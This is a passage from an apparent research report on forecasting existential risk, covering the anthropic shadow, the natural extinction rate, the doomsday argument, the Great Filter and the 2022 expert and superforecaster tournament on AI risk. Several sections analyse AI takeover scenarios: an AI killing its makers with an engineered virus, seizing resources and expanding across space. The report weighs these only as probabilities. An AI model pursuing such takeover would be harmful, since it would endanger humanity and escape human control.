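Ćirković and colleagues used the example of a volcanic eruption as large as that of Toba in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago. If such an eruption had a 50% chance of happening and a 90% chance of wiping out humanity when it did, survivors would find one in their past in only one history out of eleven. That frequency understates the true chance by a factor of 5.5. The gap widens as the disaster gets deadlier. Survivors would never find a disaster that is certain to wipe out humanity in their past, however common it is, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence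 in historically based probability estimates" for such events.

The effect should be strongest for hazards whose rates come mainly from Earth's own record, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had struck in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater. Evidence from beyond Earth avoids this problem. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the other planets have not turned into strange matter, and that their loss would probably not have killed anyone on Earth. That supports using the Moon's survival to judge the danger of strangelets from particle colliders. The Moon's survival doesn't help with vacuum decay, which would have destroyed us too.

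### From the record back to the rate

The formula is correct, but it starts from a known rate and works out what survivors will tend to see. A forecaster has the opposite problem of knowing the record and wanting the rate. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that anyone who solves that problem properly can ignore the shadow. His case rests on three claims:

1. The fact that life has survived so long is evidence that potentially deadly disasters are rare.
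2. Given that life has survived, the record is evidence for a rate higher than the observed one.
3. These effects cancel, so the true rate is probably close to the observed one.

He thinks that believers in the shadow have noticed the second claim and neglected the first.

An example with two possible disaster rates shows how the effects cancel. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 10% chance of disaster in each period, or safe, with a 1% chance. Each disaster has a 90% chance of killing everyone. Twenty periods have passed without a disaster. The chance that anyone is still alive is 0.91²⁰, or 15%, in the dangerous world and 0.991²⁰, or 83%, in the safe one. Our survival therefore lowers the probability of the dangerous world from 50% to 15%.

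The survivors then look at the record. Among planets that still have people, 80% of the dangerous ones and 98% of the safe ones would have a clean record by now, so a clean record is only slight evidence of safety. It lowers the probability of the dangerous world a little further, to 13%. Someone who takes existence as given from the start leaves out the large first update and ends at 45%.

| Record over 20 periods | Dangerous world, if existence counts as evidence | Dangerous world, if existence is taken as given |
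|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 13% | 45% |
| One disaster, which people survived | 62% | 90% |

The figures in the middle column would be the same if the disasters were harmless. The chance of surviving k disasters is (1 − Q)ᵏ in both worlds, so it multiplies both likelihoods and cancels. The figures in the right-hand column depend heavily on how deadly the disasters are. If every disaster killed everyone, a clean record would leave the probability at 50%, which is the "no confidence" result.

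The 5.5 in the Toba example applies only when people already know the chance of an eruption. If they know it is 50%, they should expect to find eruptions in only one period out of eleven. But people who find eruptions that often shouldn't necessarily conclude that the chance is 50%.

### Why Thomas counts our existence as evidence

Thomas begins with an analogy in which heads on a coin represent eruptions and a dog's bark represents extinction. Jacob flips the coin many times to estimate its bias, and the share of heads he observes is a good estimate. His dog sometimes barks when she sees heads, but this time she stays quiet throughout. Once Jacob has counted the heads, her silence is no further evidence about the coin, because her chance of staying quiet depends only on the number of heads.

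Next, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger, and studies the history of Earth. She could have found Earth dead but finds it alive, and Thomas says she should reason as Jacob does. Her contemporary Jack lives on Earth and could not have found it dead. But Jack and Jill can share everything they know, including Earth's full history and the fact that both of them exist. They then differ only in that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Knowing he is Jack could change his estimate only if being Jack was more likely at some eruption rates than at others. Thomas sees no reason why it would be and concludes that Jack should agree with Jill.

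The step from Jacob to Jill is the most disputable. Eruptions affect how many people ever live, while a barking dog doesn't, and some rules for reasoning from one's own existence treat that difference as evidence. Thomas expects disagreement and replies that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on how many people a coin toss creates.

He also examines the comparison between the anthropic shadow and survivorship bias. If researchers seek out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet, they learn nothing about the diet from the group's longevity, because they chose people who had already reached 100. They would learn a lot if they had picked ten people on the diet at random in their youth and all ten had reached 100. People who believe in the anthropic shadow assume that we are like the group chosen for its age, but the comparison alone can't show that.

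### Green skies and two guns

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, describes a planet where catastrophes kill nobody, but each one may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate predicts, and the same formula as before gives the shortfall. Yet they should estimate the rate by counting the catastrophes in their history and ignoring the sky. If there is a shadow, it must therefore come from something special about being unable to observe one's own death.

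The post tests that idea with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and live. If you could learn nothing from surviving, a trivial bribe should be enough to make you switch guns for a second round. But planning to switch gives you about a 0.1% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 50% if you plan to keep the same gun.

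The commenter Jonas Moss argued that people must take their existence as given because they can never observe the alternative. After the example of the two guns, Moss agreed that it seemed incoherent to take existence as given when learning about a risk but not when deciding how to act. Moss later withdrew the argument but remained uncomfortable with "pretending we could have observed non-existence".

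### The best defence

The strongest case for an anthropic shadow, made in the comments on *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a post that rejects the shadow, supposes that there are so many inhabited planets that somebody survives whatever the risk. Suppose 100 planets each go through a cold war. Either they all face a 99% risk of extinction and about one survives, or they all face a 10% risk and about 90 survive. The two possibilities start out equally likely.

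Suppose you regard yourself as a random member of some group of observers. If the group contains only people who, like you, live after their planet's cold war, then all of them are on surviving planets in both universes. Finding yourself on a surviving planet is then no evidence about which universe you are in, so the shadow is real and the probability of the riskier universe stays at 50%. But suppose the group also includes everyone who lived before the cold wars, with equal numbers before and after on each surviving planet. The chance of living afterwards is then 1 in 101 in the riskier universe and 90 in 190 in the other, so the probability of the riskier one falls to about 2%.

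The result depends almost entirely on whom you include in the group. *Against Anthropic Shadow* quotes Bostrom's own view that such conclusions are scientifically respectable only if they don't change much with the choice of group. It is also unclear which aliens would count as being at the same point in history as we are. Even the commenter who supplied this defence doesn't accept the anthropic shadow. Thomas's account seems the better default, though it relies on a principle about chance and existence that people can reasonably reject.

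Turchin and two anonymous coauthors still defend the anthropic shadow but draw a different warning from it, that a planet that has survived by luck may be like an overinflated balloon, which a small new disturbance could burst. They worry most about global warming passing an unknown tipping point. For natural disasters that humans don't trigger, they think the shadow would shorten estimates of Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years.

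### The natural extinction rate

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses human survival to put an upper limit on estimates of the risk from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. If nature has a constant yearly chance μ of wiping humans out, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long would be only 10% at a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, and about one in a million at 1 in 14,000. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, which gives a stricter limit if the same risk applied throughout.

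| Survival record | Chance of surviving that long at the limit | Limit per year | Limit from 2026 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.5% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.09% |
| *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.009% |

Only a species with something like science can work out its own age. If science takes a very long time to develop, then any species that asks the question will find that it has a long past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limits with four models of how humans became able to study their past:

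- a single lucky step, equally likely in any year
- a single step that becomes more likely over time
- several steps in sequence
- a fixed waiting time

When a single step was equally likely to occur in any year, the limits on the extinction rate never more than doubled, however improbable the step. A high extinction rate leaves little time for the step to occur, so the species that take it usually do so early. If species typically lasted 1,000 years and science took a million years on average to develop, the few species that developed it would typically do so within about 1,000 years. Our long past is therefore evidence against such a high extinction rate.

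This protection would disappear if science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, because we could then learn nothing about the extinction rate from having survived that long. The models in which the chance of science rises over time, or in which science takes several steps, come close to this result when they make early science almost impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that degree of certainty about its timing implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species has roughly a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years, and anyone who accepts that much luck should also allow some chance of unusually early science. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour spread through Europe and western Asia, so the timing probably wasn't fixed.

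They also checked the limits against evidence that depends less on human survival, and the limits were consistent with it. Estimates of the mammal extinction rate from fossils are no higher than about 1.8 per million species-years. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

Thomas thinks the correction was unnecessary. The models assume that humans developed science at some point, but a species that faces frequent extinction is less likely to survive long enough to do so. Our having developed science is therefore also evidence of a low extinction rate, and including it gives exactly the uncorrected limits. In practice, the two sides differ little unless developing science early was almost impossible.

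Tegmark and Bostrom had tried to avoid the problem in a different way. They argued that if cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, whereas Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they derived an upper limit of one sterilising event per billion years. Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that this works only for catastrophes that also prevent later planets from forming. Vacuum decay would do so, but asteroid impacts destroy only planets that already exist.

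The natural extinction rate implies that nature contributes very little to the chance of human extinction this century. It doesn't limit the risk from AI, because it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use nuclear war as an example. Kennedy's lower estimate of the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was one in three. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, that estimate would imply about a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year, more than four times their loosest limit on the yearly natural rate.

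### Whether surviving the Cold War tells us anything

*we live in the luckiest timeline* applies the anthropic shadow to modern dangers, arguing that surviving the Cold War gives "basically zero insight" into existential risks because we could only be alive in a world that survived. If this were right, we could learn nothing about how dangerous nuclear weapons are from decades without nuclear war.

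The claim holds only if people should take their existence as given and a nuclear war would have left nobody to look back. Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war has been either 3% or 0.3%, with each equally likely before anyone looked at the record. The table shows the probability of the higher rate after 77 years without such a war.

| Chance that a nuclear war kills everyone | If existence counts as evidence | If existence is taken as given |
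|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 11% |
| 50% | 11% | 26% |
| 100% | 11% | 50% |

Only the bottom right figure supports "zero insight". *Extinction of the human species* gives the elimination of virtually everyone as a condition for extinction, and most nuclear wars would probably fall far short of that. A war that killed half of humanity might create a partial shadow, because fewer people would be left to look back, but hundreds of millions or billions of people would still know that it had happened.

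Participants in a discussion of *nuclear war anthropics* considered someone who would have put the chance of war at perhaps 25% in many of the near misses. If ten independent crises each had a 25% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would be only 5.6%. If each had a 2% chance, it would be 82%. The absence of war therefore favours 2% over 25% by a factor of about 15, so this person should suspect that 25% was too high. The anthropic shadow would be a reason to keep the 25% only if nearly every such war would have killed everyone.

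A close call can still reveal a danger that a clean record hides. A commenter on *anthropically blind* imagines tossing several coins at once and dying if they all come up 1. Each coin either always shows 0 or is fair. If there are two coins and you have seen each show a 1, but never both together, then both must be fair. The next toss has a 1 in 4 chance of killing you, however many you have survived. The reply was that the same reasoning would work if two 1s won you a diamond. Close calls are ordinary evidence about how often the separate safeguards fail, and we can use them without settling how to reason from our own existence.

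### What this means for AI

A new kind of event has no past record for an anthropic shadow to distort, and nobody estimates the risk from advanced AI from a long record of surviving it. Even if we count the last four years as a test, the result hardly depends on which view of the shadow is right. If our existence counts as evidence, four years without an AI catastrophe multiply the odds that the yearly hazard is 3% rather than 0.3% by 0.9. If our existence is taken as given and any catastrophe would have killed everyone, the odds don't change. Either way, those years are weak evidence about more capable systems that nobody has built yet.

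The anthropic shadow could still affect an estimate for AI indirectly, by making the record of feared inventions less reassuring, mainly for inventions that might have killed everyone. The clearest examples are the fears about igniting the atmosphere and making strangelets, whose harmless outcomes were already weak evidence about AI.

Even if our survival completely hid past danger, that would only cancel the reassurance from the record, and would not be evidence of danger. A forecaster would return to the probability they held before looking at past inventions. For someone who started at 1 in 10,000, the record had barely lowered the estimate, so discarding the record would change almost nothing. The estimate of someone who started much higher would rise more, but they would need to explain where their high starting point came from.

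The effect also matters much less for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity than for extinction. The Black Death appears in the historical record because most people survived it, and most people could also survive an AI catastrophe short of extinction.

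## The doomsday argument and the silent sky

Each of us was born at a particular point in human history, and astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations. Some philosophers and scientists treat one of these facts as evidence, independent of any beliefs about AI, that humanity will end soon. Their claims go further than the anthropic shadow, which at most cancels the reassurance people take from a safe past.

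### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. According to *Forecast for the Next Eon*, the philosopher John Leslie first published it in 1989, and Richard Gott published his own version in *Nature* in 1993.

An urn illustrates the reasoning. Suppose it holds either ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, or a thousand, numbered 1 to 1,000, and you draw number 7. You had a 1 in 10 chance of drawing that ball from the smaller set and a 1 in 1,000 chance from the larger one, so the draw multiplies the odds that the urn holds ten balls by 100.

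Carter and Leslie treat your place in the order of human births like the number on the ball. About 117 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the total number of people who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you are equally likely to be any of them, your chance of having your birth rank is 1 in 200 billion in the first case and 1 in 200 trillion in the second. That is a Bayes factor of 1,000 in favor of the smaller total. Someone who had given the smaller total a 1% chance should now give it 91%.

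This calculation relies on what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class. "Reference class" here means the set of observers you might have been.

*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* defends a reply based on a different rule, the self-indication assumption. Under this rule, your existence favors hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. A history with 200 trillion people has a thousand times as many people you could have been as one with 200 billion, so your existence multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000. Your early birth rank then divides them by 1,000. Someone who started with 1% for the smaller total therefore ends with 1%, and the doomsday argument has no effect.

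### Objections to the two assumptions

As with the anthropic shadow, the result of self-sampling depends on whom you include in the reference class, which might extend to Neanderthals, young children or future AI systems. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) lists other replies, including the objection that nobody drew us at random from anything. It also argues that applying the reasoning to oneself can lead to solipsism, the belief that nobody else exists.

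In a paper listed in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, Bostrom used Adam and Eve to show how strange self-sampling can be. Suppose they know that they have a 50% chance of pregnancy, that a pregnancy would lead to 200 billion descendants, and that otherwise they will be the only two people ever to exist. Under self-sampling, they would be very unlikely to be among the first two people if all those descendants were going to exist, so the chance of pregnancy falls to about 1 in 100 billion, even though nothing about their bodies has changed.

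A further problem with Gott's version is that its result depends on whether we measure humanity's total span in births or in years. He assumes that we are equally likely to be at any point in that span. At about 130 million births a year, some 9.6 billion more people will be born by 2100. If we use births, the chance that humanity ends by then is 9.6 ÷ (117 + 9.6), or 7.6%. If we use years, with *Homo sapiens* 200,000 years old, it is 74 ÷ 200,074, or 0.04%. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) reports that Radford Neal rejected Gott's argument because it rests only on an "unsupported" assumption that we are typical.

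The self-indication assumption has equally odd results. Bostrom imagines physicists with two theories that fit the evidence equally well, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them they don't need an experiment, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. *The Noonday Argument* points out that the doomsday argument is presumptuous in the opposite direction, since it also produces near certainty about things nobody has observed. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* examines several arguments for self-indication and finds them flawed or inconclusive. People who reject the doomsday argument may therefore need a reason other than self-indication.

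Self-indication may not defeat every version of the doomsday argument, either. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) allows for observers in other places and finds that favoring more observers in total need not mean expecting more of them here. He estimates the risk at about 0.2% a year, or 14% by 2100, with or without self-indication. His result still requires us to treat ourselves as a random draw.

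### What a small total would mean

Even if the doomsday argument works, it gives no information about the cause of doom. Suppose you assign a 1% chance that AI limits the number of people who ever live to 200 billion, a 1% chance that something else does, and a 98% chance that the number reaches 200 trillion. A Bayes factor of 1,000 in favor of the smaller total would raise the first two chances to about 48% each. The risk from AI would be much higher, but it would still be half of the combined risk.

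The argument also barely distinguishes a disaster this century from one six centuries away, although it weighs heavily against a vast future. At the present birth rate, humanity would reach a total of 127 billion births around 2100 and 200 billion in about 640 years. The argument favors the lower total by a Bayes factor of only 1.6.

The total number of humans who ever live could be small without a catastrophe. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that intelligent species learn to control their reproduction and then dwindle. Descendants who no longer count as human, or conscious machines, might also replace us peacefully. If those successors belong to your reference class, the doomsday argument predicts that there will be few of them too, so it counts against an AI takeover that fills the galaxy with conscious machines as much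 as against a long human future. If they don't, the outcome could be good even if the number of humans is small.

The doomsday argument deserves little weight in an estimate of AI risk. Someone who starts with a 10% chance of the smaller total of humans ever born, and gives the argument a 5% chance of being sound, would end up at about 14% by taking a weighted average of the results with and without the argument. That 14% would cover every cause over several centuries, including futures that nobody would call doom.

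### The Great Filter

At Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where are they?" Our galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, so even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one would imply many civilisations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord note in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that most estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy are around ten million years, a tiny fraction of its age. Yet nobody has found a trace of such settlement.

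In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) turned Fermi's question into an argument about our future. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and a few members of a species are enough to colonize a new one. Hanson therefore gave our descendants at least a one in a thousand chance of spreading across the universe within a million years and visibly changing the places they settled. But no life around any of the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have done this.

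Hanson listed nine steps from dead matter to expansion through space: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and the expansion itself. At least one of these steps must be far harder than it looks. He called the combined obstacle the Great Filter and asked how much of it we have already passed.

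If none of 10²¹ stars has produced an expanding civilisation, the chance per star is probably not much more than 1 in 10²¹. Suppose one star in 10¹² produces a civilisation like ours. There would then have been a billion such civilisations, each with at most about a one in a billion chance of expanding, and our prospects would be terrible. But if only one star in 10²¹ produces a civilisation like ours, the silence is compatible with our having any chance of expanding.

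Finding life elsewhere would therefore be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) quotes Bostrom: "I hope that our Mars probes discover nothing."

Life appeared early in Earth's history, but that doesn't show that the first step was easy. Hanson compares evolution to a burglar with one hour to pick five locks, which take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where the burglar opens all five in time, the three hardest take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. Observers exist only on planets that passed every step, so the time a hard step took is almost no evidence of how hard it was. Hanson thought most of the filter probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence.

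### Whether AI could be the filter

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that AI destroys nearly all civilisations before they can settle other planets. He suggests that AI in weapons systems might start a nuclear war, or that a superintelligent AI might kill its makers with an engineered virus. If he is right, civilisations would send radio signals for only 100 to 200 years.

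He uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which communicating civilisations arise by how long they last. With optimistic values for the biological steps, one arises in the galaxy every hundred years. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at a time, so the failure of radio searches is unsurprising.

The result depends on those optimistic values. Garrett puts the combined biological and technological factors at about 1 in 10 and notes that biologists suggest far lower numbers. If the combined figure were 1 in a million, only one civilisation would exist at a time, even if civilisations lasted ten million years.

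Garrett's rate also implies about 100 million civilisations in the galaxy over ten billion years. If AI outlived its makers in even a few cases and spread, we might expect to see the results. Garrett grants that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel, so his explanation requires the machines to die out as well.

*Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) develops this objection from Hanson's remark that a hostile superintelligence should be visible. An AI that took over a planet to gain resources would have much the same reasons to take over others. The silent sky is therefore as much evidence against AI takeover being common as it is against civilizations commonly surviving.

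In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller (2018) calls the Great Filter and hostile AI "anti-correlated" for this reason and describes models in which convincing evidence for both dangers is less alarming than convincing evidence for only one. This can happen if evidence for each danger is less likely to appear when the other danger is real than when neither is, because the two pieces of evidence then partly cancel.

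The objection to AI as the filter fails in several cases:

- The AI stops working once its makers are gone. Dougan expects machines to remain tools that need people to run them.
- The AI survives but has no use for resources beyond its own planet or star.
- The AI expands without visible effects. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the silence does not rule out quiet machine expansion.
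- The AI expands at nearly the speed of light, so that hardly anyone sees it before it arrives.
- Travel between stars is impossible for machines and living things alike.

Only the first two would make AI the filter. If expansion is invisible, too fast to see or impossible, we wouldn't see successful civilisations either, and the silence would be little evidence of whether civilisations usually survive. A filter must also be extremely reliable. Sandberg and colleagues point out that if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% would leave the silence almost as puzzling. To be the filter, AI would have to fail to spread from nearly every civilisation that built it, whatever it was built to do.

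### Why an empty sky may be unsurprising

Sandberg and colleagues argue that the puzzle mostly comes from using single best guesses for quantities that nobody knows. In their toy example, the chance of a civilisation arising around a star is the product of nine factors, each with a best guess of 0.1. That gives an average of one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If each factor is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, its average is still 0.1, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to 21%, because several low factors can multiply to a very small number.

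The real uncertainty is much wider. Nobody knows how life begins, and Sandberg and colleagues think that reasonable estimates of how often it does so on a suitable planet span at least 200 orders of magnitude. Given this and the other unknowns, they find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before considering the silence. The silence raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6% and the second to between 39% and 85%, depending on which observations they include.

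The silence most reduces the estimates of the factors that are most uncertain. The median estimate for the share of planets where life begins falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while that for the lifetime of a civilisation falls by a factor of about two at most. Sandberg and colleagues therefore call the silence "only very weak evidence" about whether humans will soon go extinct. Their conclusion would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude. Finding that life had started independently on Mars would greatly narrow that uncertainty.

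A simplified example shows what this means for AI. Suppose there are either no other civilisations near enough to matter or 1,000 whose expansion we would have seen. If the 1,000 exist and each civilisation that reaches our stage has a 99.9% chance of ending quietly, the chance that they all do so is 37%. If most civilisations at our stage expand instead, that chance is practically zero.

| What usually happens | Before looking at the sky | After, if 1,000 others had a 50% chance of existing | After, if 1,000 others certainly existed |
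|---|---|---|---|
| The makers survive and expand | 80% | 77% | Almost 0% |
| AI takes over and expands | 10% | 9.6% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% end without expanding | 10% | 13% | Almost 100% |

Only someone already sure that other civilisations have existed should treat the silent sky as strong evidence that civilisations die out quietly. It changes little for anyone who thinks we may well be alone. The silence also slightly lowers the probability of the kind of AI takeover that most worries people.

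### How self-indication brings the filter back

The self-indication assumption removes much of this reassurance. It cancels the original doomsday argument but, as Katja Grace argued in 2010, it also creates a new one. The assumption favours a universe with many civilisations like ours, and if such a universe is silent, that suggests civilisations usually end quietly. In the example, it multiplies the odds of there being 1,001 civilisations rather than one by about 1,000, which raises the chance that civilisations usually end quietly from 13% to 98%.

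In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, Olson and Ord (2021) derived how self-indication changes estimates of q, the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand between galaxies. If the rate at which such civilisations appear is uncertain over many orders of magnitude, self-indication divides the prior probability of each value of q by q. Someone who thought 1% and 50% equally likely should now be 98% confident in 1%. Self-indication favours low values of q because they leave more of the universe empty for civilisations like ours to arise in.

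Olson and Ord find that this update raises the probability of every independent danger that all civilisations must get past before they expand. But an AI that destroyed its makers and then expanded would count towards q, so the update makes that outcome less likely and raises the probability only of dangers after which nothing expands.

*SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's original argument ignored what we know about our date in cosmic history. Olson and Ord include the date in their model, and their result does not depend on it. The argument that civilisations almost always fail would not hold if expanding civilisations could simulate enormous numbers of people with experiences like ours, because self-indication would then favour a universe in which such civilisations are common and we are simulated.

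Their model also makes a prediction that people could check sooner. Self-indication favours slow expansion even more strongly than rare expansion. Under that assumption, someone undecided between top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light should be 99.9% sure of the lower one. Olson and Ord say that if much faster spacecraft prove practical, the pessimism about survival loses its support too.

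### Hanson's later model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start from a different puzzle, which is that humans seem to have arrived very early. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, and if intelligent life needs several hard steps, most of it should appear on long-lived planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by supposing that "loud" civilisations expand, change what they occupy and leave no room for newcomers, so any other civilisation must arise before the loud ones reach its region.

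"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe and would meet our descendants in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In its model, we don't see them because they expand at more than half the speed of light. Their ships follow closely behind the light that would reveal them, so they already occupy most of the places from which they would be visible.

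On this account, the sky could be silent even if most civilisations don't die young. Hanson and colleagues estimate that we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if quiet civilisations outnumber loud ones by more than 10,000 to one. Finding one would therefore suggest that our own chance of becoming loud was below 1 in 10,000, while finding none is compatible with a much higher chance. But a loud civilisation might be an AI that had replaced its makers, so a high chance of becoming loud doesn't imply a high chance of human survival.

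The model is speculative. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) notes that it is in tension with the principle that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales, though astronomers could test the model by searching distant galaxies.

How much the silent sky should change an estimate of AI catastrophe depends on the kind of catastrophe. It has almost no bearing on one that kills a tenth of humanity, because the survivors could still expand into space thousands of years later. For a takeover by AI that goes on to gather resources across space, it supports a Bayes factor of about 1 or slightly less. It supports a modest increase in the probability that AI kills everyone and then stops working, and a large increase only for people who accept the self-indication assumption or are confident that life is common.

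## How far experts and superforecasters disagree, and why

Even if past disasters and the lack of signs of alien civilizations offer little guidance, the opinions of well-informed people are another source of evidence. AI researchers know the technology, and superforecasters, people with a proven record of top accuracy on short-range forecasting questions, know how to turn messy evidence into probabilities. Their opinions could therefore change an estimate even without an explanation of their reasons. But the two groups have given very different answers about AI, and researchers have run several studies to find out why.

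### The 2022 tournament

Philip Tetlock's research team ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though some summaries swap the two numbers. The experts were 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate change, and 15 in long-run risks in general.

Participants worked on 59 questions. As Clancy describes, they first made forecasts alone and then discussed them online, superforecasters with other superforecasters and experts with other experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone argued and forecast again. In a fourth round, participants revised their forecasts once more.

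The tournament's organisers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly because feedback comes so slowly. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. A prediction that the experts' median will be 3% can be checked within months. If careful people tend towards the truth, anyone trying to predict their answers has a reason to look for the truth too. Participants could also earn bonuses for persuasive written arguments.

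The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, its reader comments, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, "experts" means specialists in the row's subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
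| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The tournament's lead author explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that it counted a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. This report uses almost the same definition, so the 12% and 2.13% are directly comparable with its other estimates of AI catastrophe.

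The extinction figures are usually quoted as a disagreement about AI, but they seem to partly reflect a disagreement about how easily anything could kill everyone. The gap in percentage points was largest for AI, but nuclear specialists exceeded superforecasters on nuclear extinction by nearly the same factor as experts did on AI extinction. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. The gap on catastrophe looks more specific to AI, because the groups differed by a factor of only about two on catastrophe from all causes.

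Superforecasters also expected very advanced AI to arrive later. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they expected it later than Cotra's model implies when run with their own forecasts of computing costs and spending. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of extinction caused by AI was 0.225%, rising to 1% on the assumption that such AI would arrive by 2070. Later timelines therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, since 1% is still a third of the experts' figure and the experts would presumably have raised theirs too on the same assumption.

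Participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Who the experts were

The organisers looked for experts at universities, AI companies and organisations that work on existential risk. They also advertised on blogs and Twitter, and *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* appeared on the online forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a major danger. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

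Someone who thinks AI is harmless will rarely spend 200 hours a year trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. High estimates among people who do this work therefore partly reflect who chooses to do it, and they would be high even if the arguments for the risk were poor. This is a reason to discount the 3% somewhat, but it is hard to say by how much, because the 42% covers all 80 experts and the 3% comes only from the AI specialists.

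Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 39 experts remained, including about 16 AI specialists if they left at the same rate as the others. One reader suggested that the tournament was a much stranger commitment for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world. This is only a guess, because the participants took no personality test.

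Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format of the question. In the organisers' survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds, though the examples they saw first also differed. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the public's median estimates differed by a factor of about 750,000, so even a much smaller effect could matter. The participants' background material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

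### Why so few people changed their minds

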